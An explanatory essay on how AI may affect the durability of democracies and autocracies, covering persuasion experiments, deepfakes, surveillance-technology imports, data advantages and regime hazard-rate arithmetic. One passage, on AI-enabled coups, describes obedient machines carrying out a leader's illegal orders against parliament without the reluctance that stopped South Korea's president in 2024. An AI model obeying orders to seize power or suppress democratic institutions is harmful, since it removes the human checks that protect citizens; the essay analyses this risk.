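A party that loses an election accepts the result if it expects a fair chance of winning a later one. For example, if each term in office is worth 10 to the party and it has a 50% chance of winning each of the next five elections, waiting is worth 25. A coup with a 30% chance of securing the current term and the next five is worth 18. If the government rigs the system so that the party's chance in each election falls to 10%, waiting is worth 5, and the coup becomes tempting.

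Courts and a free press help preserve that chance. Journalists can tell voters about failures the government wants to hide, and judges can stop the government from jailing journalists or banning its rivals. The secret ballot also removes two obstacles to opposition that dictators rely on, because a voter doesn't have to hide her opinion from the police or wait for her neighbours to act first.

In a pluralistic regime, discontent can remove a government without removing the regime. Botswana's governing party lost power in 2024 after 58 years, and the president conceded within days. The constitutional rules may survive even mass protests. Protesters drove Sri Lanka's president from his palace in 2022, but parliament chose a successor under the constitution, and voters chose another president two years later. In Bangladesh, where the government had made fair elections impossible, the protests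 of 2024 ended with perhaps 1,400 people dead, the prime minister in exile and parliament dissolved.

Counting protests is a bad way to compare the durability of different kinds of regime, because a protest in a democracy may simply be an early sign that the government will lose the next election. Two neighbouring countries illustrate this, though they can't prove the point.

### What AI may do to elections and debate

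*Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia* (2026) says that in January 2025 it was still hard to tell how much difference AI had made to the 2024 elections, which many people had expected it to disrupt. Campaigns and foreign governments did use AI, and the paper lists chatbots that imitated politicians, fake newspapers, sexual images of female candidates, and synthetic videos in which dead national leaders endorsed candidates.

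AI can change people's minds. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In an open election, however, both sides can use the same models. If each side wins over 3% of the voters, the effects cancel out, but if only the government has access, 3% would decide many elections. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) argues that AI amplifies good and bad actors alike, and that it could provide the advertisements and campaign staff that a poorly funded challenger can't afford.

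Besides the danger of AI persuading people, there is a danger that they stop believing anything. In a summer 2025 survey of Californians about AI and elections, only 8% were very confident that they could tell real online content from fake (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The survey measured confidence, not ability, and some doubt is healthy. But a politician caught on tape benefits if voters assume that any recording could be fake. PRIO thinks AI could damage trust within autocracies too, because people who keep running into censorship and surveillance may lose confidence in the institutions behind them.

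AI might also improve public decisions. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers reported on a system that read the opinions of small groups of British people and wrote statements each group might agree on. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. But the participants had agreed to a calm discussion, unlike most people arguing about politics online.

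Wider access to AI does not guarantee equal gains. *The AI Democratization Paradox* studied machine translation in more than 100 language editions of Wikipedia. Translation led to many more articles in a wide range of languages without lowering their quality, but a disproportionate share of the gains went to the editions that already had the most resources.

Concentrated power is probably a greater danger to rich democracies than fake videos. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, warn that AI could concentrate wealth and power until only the façade of democracy remains. AI could also remove part of what has kept rich democracies safe. Workers produce most of the wealth in today's rich countries, and a civil war would kill them or drive them away. In an automated economy, someone who captured the government might get the data centres and factories undamaged. Przeworski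 and Limongi left the main oil states out of their figures, so we can't infer much from the record of rich democracies about countries whose income comes mostly from something a ruler can seize.

Their explanation would still partly hold, because people who were already comfortable would have little reason to risk their lives for a larger share. But *AI-enabled coups* points out that a coup that relied on AI would need far fewer people to take that risk.

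A coup that used obedient machines could avoid the kind of resistance that stopped South Korea's president in 2024. That December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Citizens gathered outside, many soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly, and enough lawmakers got in to vote the decree down within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, and voters elected the opposition candidate in June. Machines that obeyed Yoon would have carried out his orders without the soldiers' reluctance. They might have protected parliament if their builders had made them refuse illegal orders, but somebody would have had to decide in advance which orders were illegal and keep the president from changing that decision.

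### Countries between democracy and autocracy

Settled regimes of both kinds tend to change slowly. Pirker-Diaz, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws of political regime dynamics*, used 25 V-Dem measures of elections, speech and association to track 172 countries from 1900 to 2021. They borrowed a formula from the physics of drifting particles, in which the average squared distance a country moves in *t* years is proportional to

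*t*^α.

If α is 1, a country moves at random each year, regardless of how it moved the year before. If α is below 1, something holds the country back, and if it is above 1, the country tends to keep moving in the same direction. Democracies and stable autocracies had values below 1, while autocracies that had begun to destabilise had values above 1. An autocracy can therefore look stable for decades and then change very fast, as the Soviet Union did.

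The political scientist Ian Bremmer made a related argument about 20 years ago with his "J-curve", which he revisits in an essay in Dhaka Courier. He argues that mature democracies are stable because they are open, that consolidated autocracies are stable because they are closed, and that countries in between are the most likely to break down under stress. He thinks the internet once favoured citizens and open systems, but that AI now favours whoever controls the largest closed models. In the version of the essay in Oman Observer (2025), he hopes that decentralised, open-source models will win instead.

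PRIO argues that AI matters most in these in-between countries. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations before it added AI. A government without such a network can now buy cameras, software and databases as a package. PRIO lists Myanmar's military junta among the interested governments, but also those of Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia. The equipment tends to outlast the government that bought it, because removing a camera network connected to the national identity database is slow and unpopular with the police.

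But the same history suggests that the packages may disappoint their buyers. If China's system depends on people who know their neighbours and knock on doors, a country that imports only the cameras lacks the part that is harder to acquire. A leader who is gradually taking over a democracy may not need that part, however, because he only has to watch the journalists, judges and opposition organisers who could make him lose the next election.

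A study of trade in surveillance AI supports PRIO's view, with some limits. The researchers write in Taipei Times (2024) that mature democracies did not import more facial recognition technology in response to unrest. In other countries, imports of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest coincided with elections becoming less fair, less peaceful and less credible. Imports from the United States showed a similar but less certain pattern, so the problem is not limited to Chinese exports. The researchers do not claim that the technology caused the decline, and a leader who already plans to rig an election has reason to buy it beforehand.

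In *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, Chu, Chang and Lin (2025) conclude that AI and other information technology held back democracy in many countries over the previous ten years. Using statistical tests of three hypotheses and a mathematical model, they mainly argue that AI is more useful to whoever has more data. Governments hold tax, health, police and travel records that civil society groups can't see.

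In a simple example, a government and its opponents each start with 10 units of strength, and AI adds to each side's strength in proportion to the data it holds. If the government has eight times as much data, AI that adds one unit to its opponents' strength adds eight to its own, leaving the government with 18 and its opponents with 11. Chu and colleagues expect AI to strengthen both sides, but the government much more, in authoritarian countries and fragile democracies. Laws that stop ministries from combining their records, and that open some of those records to the public, would reduce the government's advantage.

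Chehoudi's *Artificial intelligence and democracy* also found that more AI development went with less democracy, in a study of 72 countries that published national AI strategies between 2010 and 2023. Like Haber and Menaldo's work on oil, it compares each country with its own past. It also controls for changes that affected all countries in the same year, such as the pandemic.

Neither study can easily show that AI caused the decline. A president who weakens the courts may then invest in AI to watch his opponents, which would produce the same correlation even though the decline came first. AI may have made the decline worse, but it didn't start it. In V-Dem's figures, the level of democracy experienced by the average person peaked in 2003, before governments made much use of AI. By 2025, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005, and the most common method was still media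 censorship, which governments practised long before they had computers.

### Growth, war and the pessimists' theory

A regime that keeps its people quiet can still lose to a richer or stronger rival. If two countries start with economies of equal size and one grows by 5% a year while the other grows by 3%, the faster-growing economy is about 47% larger after 20 years and more than two and a half times as large after 50. The richer country can then afford more weapons, and officials in the poorer one may start to wonder whether their system works, as Soviet officials of Gorbachev's generation did.

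The economist Noah Smith set out the pessimistic case in 2020 and republished it on Noahpinion in 2023 as *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century*. Drawing on the historian Paul Kennedy, he argues that the states that made best use of each period's main technology have done best. Better public finance helped Britain and France in the 17th and 18th centuries, and manufacturing helped the United States and Germany in the 19th. This century, states might compete on how well they endure internal unrest. Social media makes protest easier everywhere, but only authoritarian states censor it thoroughly, and AI lets them watch everyone as well. The internet would then favour authoritarian states in the long run.

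Smith says he neither believes the theory nor fully disbelieves it. He acknowledges that constant surveillance might make people rebellious, or just listless and unproductive. He also notes that Henry Farrell is highly sceptical.

The weakest step in the argument is from protest to collapse. Smith mentions the huge American protests of 2020 and the recent protests in France, but neither country's regime fell. American voters replaced their president that November, and France re-elected its president in 2022. Smith also wrote in 2023 that deepfakes seemed to have swung an election in Slovakia. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik examined the case in 2024 and thought this view overstated the effect of one fake recording in a country where distrust and pro-Russian disinformation were already widespread.

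His argument is stronger if unrest ends a democracy indirectly, by leading voters to elect someone who then dismantles it. This would fit the evidence that elected leaders are now the main danger to democracies.

*Democratic Deterrence of Middle Powers in Great Power Rivalry* summarises the political scientist Matthew Kroenig's argument that democracies are better than autocracies at creating wealth, forming alliances and fighting wars. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies had won more than 90% of the wars they started since 1816, partly because their leaders feared losing office and so chose wars they expected to win. AI could make those leaders less cautious, because if drones did most of the fighting, fewer soldiers would die and voters would have less reason to punish a leader for going to war.

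It is not clear which system will gain more from AI in science and industry. *Most science is published from countries lacking in democracy* reports that 78% of scientific publications in 2024 came from countries without good or satisfactory press freedom. This is weak evidence against Kroenig, because that year's press freedom index put the United States in this group. A more useful result is that publications grew no faster or slower in countries whose democracy scores fell between 2006 and 2024 than in others. However, the number of papers is a poor measure of their originality, and a decline in democracy might take longer than 18 years to affect research.

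Much of the democratic advantage in AI also depends on one country. Smith ranked the United States first in AI and China second. If American democracy failed, the strongest AI companies would work under an authoritarian government, and Kroenig's argument about what democracies do well would no longer apply to them.

### Comparing the hazards

Half of all authoritarian regimes since 1946 have lasted less than 14 years, which implies about a 5% chance of ending in any given year. For rich democracies, the annual chance was probably no more than 0.4%. If AI cut the authoritarian figure to 3%, authoritarian regimes would outlast rich democracies on average only if AI also raised the democracies' figure more than sevenfold. Poor democracies already faced an annual chance of 5% or more, so authoritarian regimes would outlast them on average without any such increase.

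How many countries of each kind there will be depends on both hazards. Przeworski and Limongi show that if a dictatorship has a yearly chance *a* of becoming a democracy and a democracy has a yearly chance *d* of becoming a dictatorship, the share of countries that are democracies eventually settles at

*a* / (*a* + *d*).

The first row below uses their figures for countries with incomes above $5,000. The others show what AI might do to them.

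| | Dictatorships becoming democracies each year | Democracies becoming dictatorships each year | Share of democracies in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, 1950–1990 | 5.7% | 0.23% | 96% |
| AI doubles both hazards | 11.4% | 0.46% | 96% |
| AI cuts both to a tenth | 0.57% | 0.023% | 96% |
| AI halves the first and doubles the second | 2.85% | 0.46% | 86% |
| AI cuts the first to a tenth and multiplies the second by ten | 0.57% | 2.3% | 20% |

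The last row is extreme, but it roughly matches the pessimists' fear that AI will protect dictators and help elected leaders become dictators. Halving one hazard and doubling the other would be a large effect for any technology, but most rich countries would still end up as democracies.

If AI reduced the hazards of both kinds of regime by the same factor, the long-run share would not change, but the world would take much longer to reach it. At the observed rates, half the gap between the starting share and the long-run share closes in about 11 years. With both hazards a tenth as high, that takes about 116 years. Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living in the autocracies. An equal gain in durability would therefore leave many of those people under autocracy for the rest of their lives.
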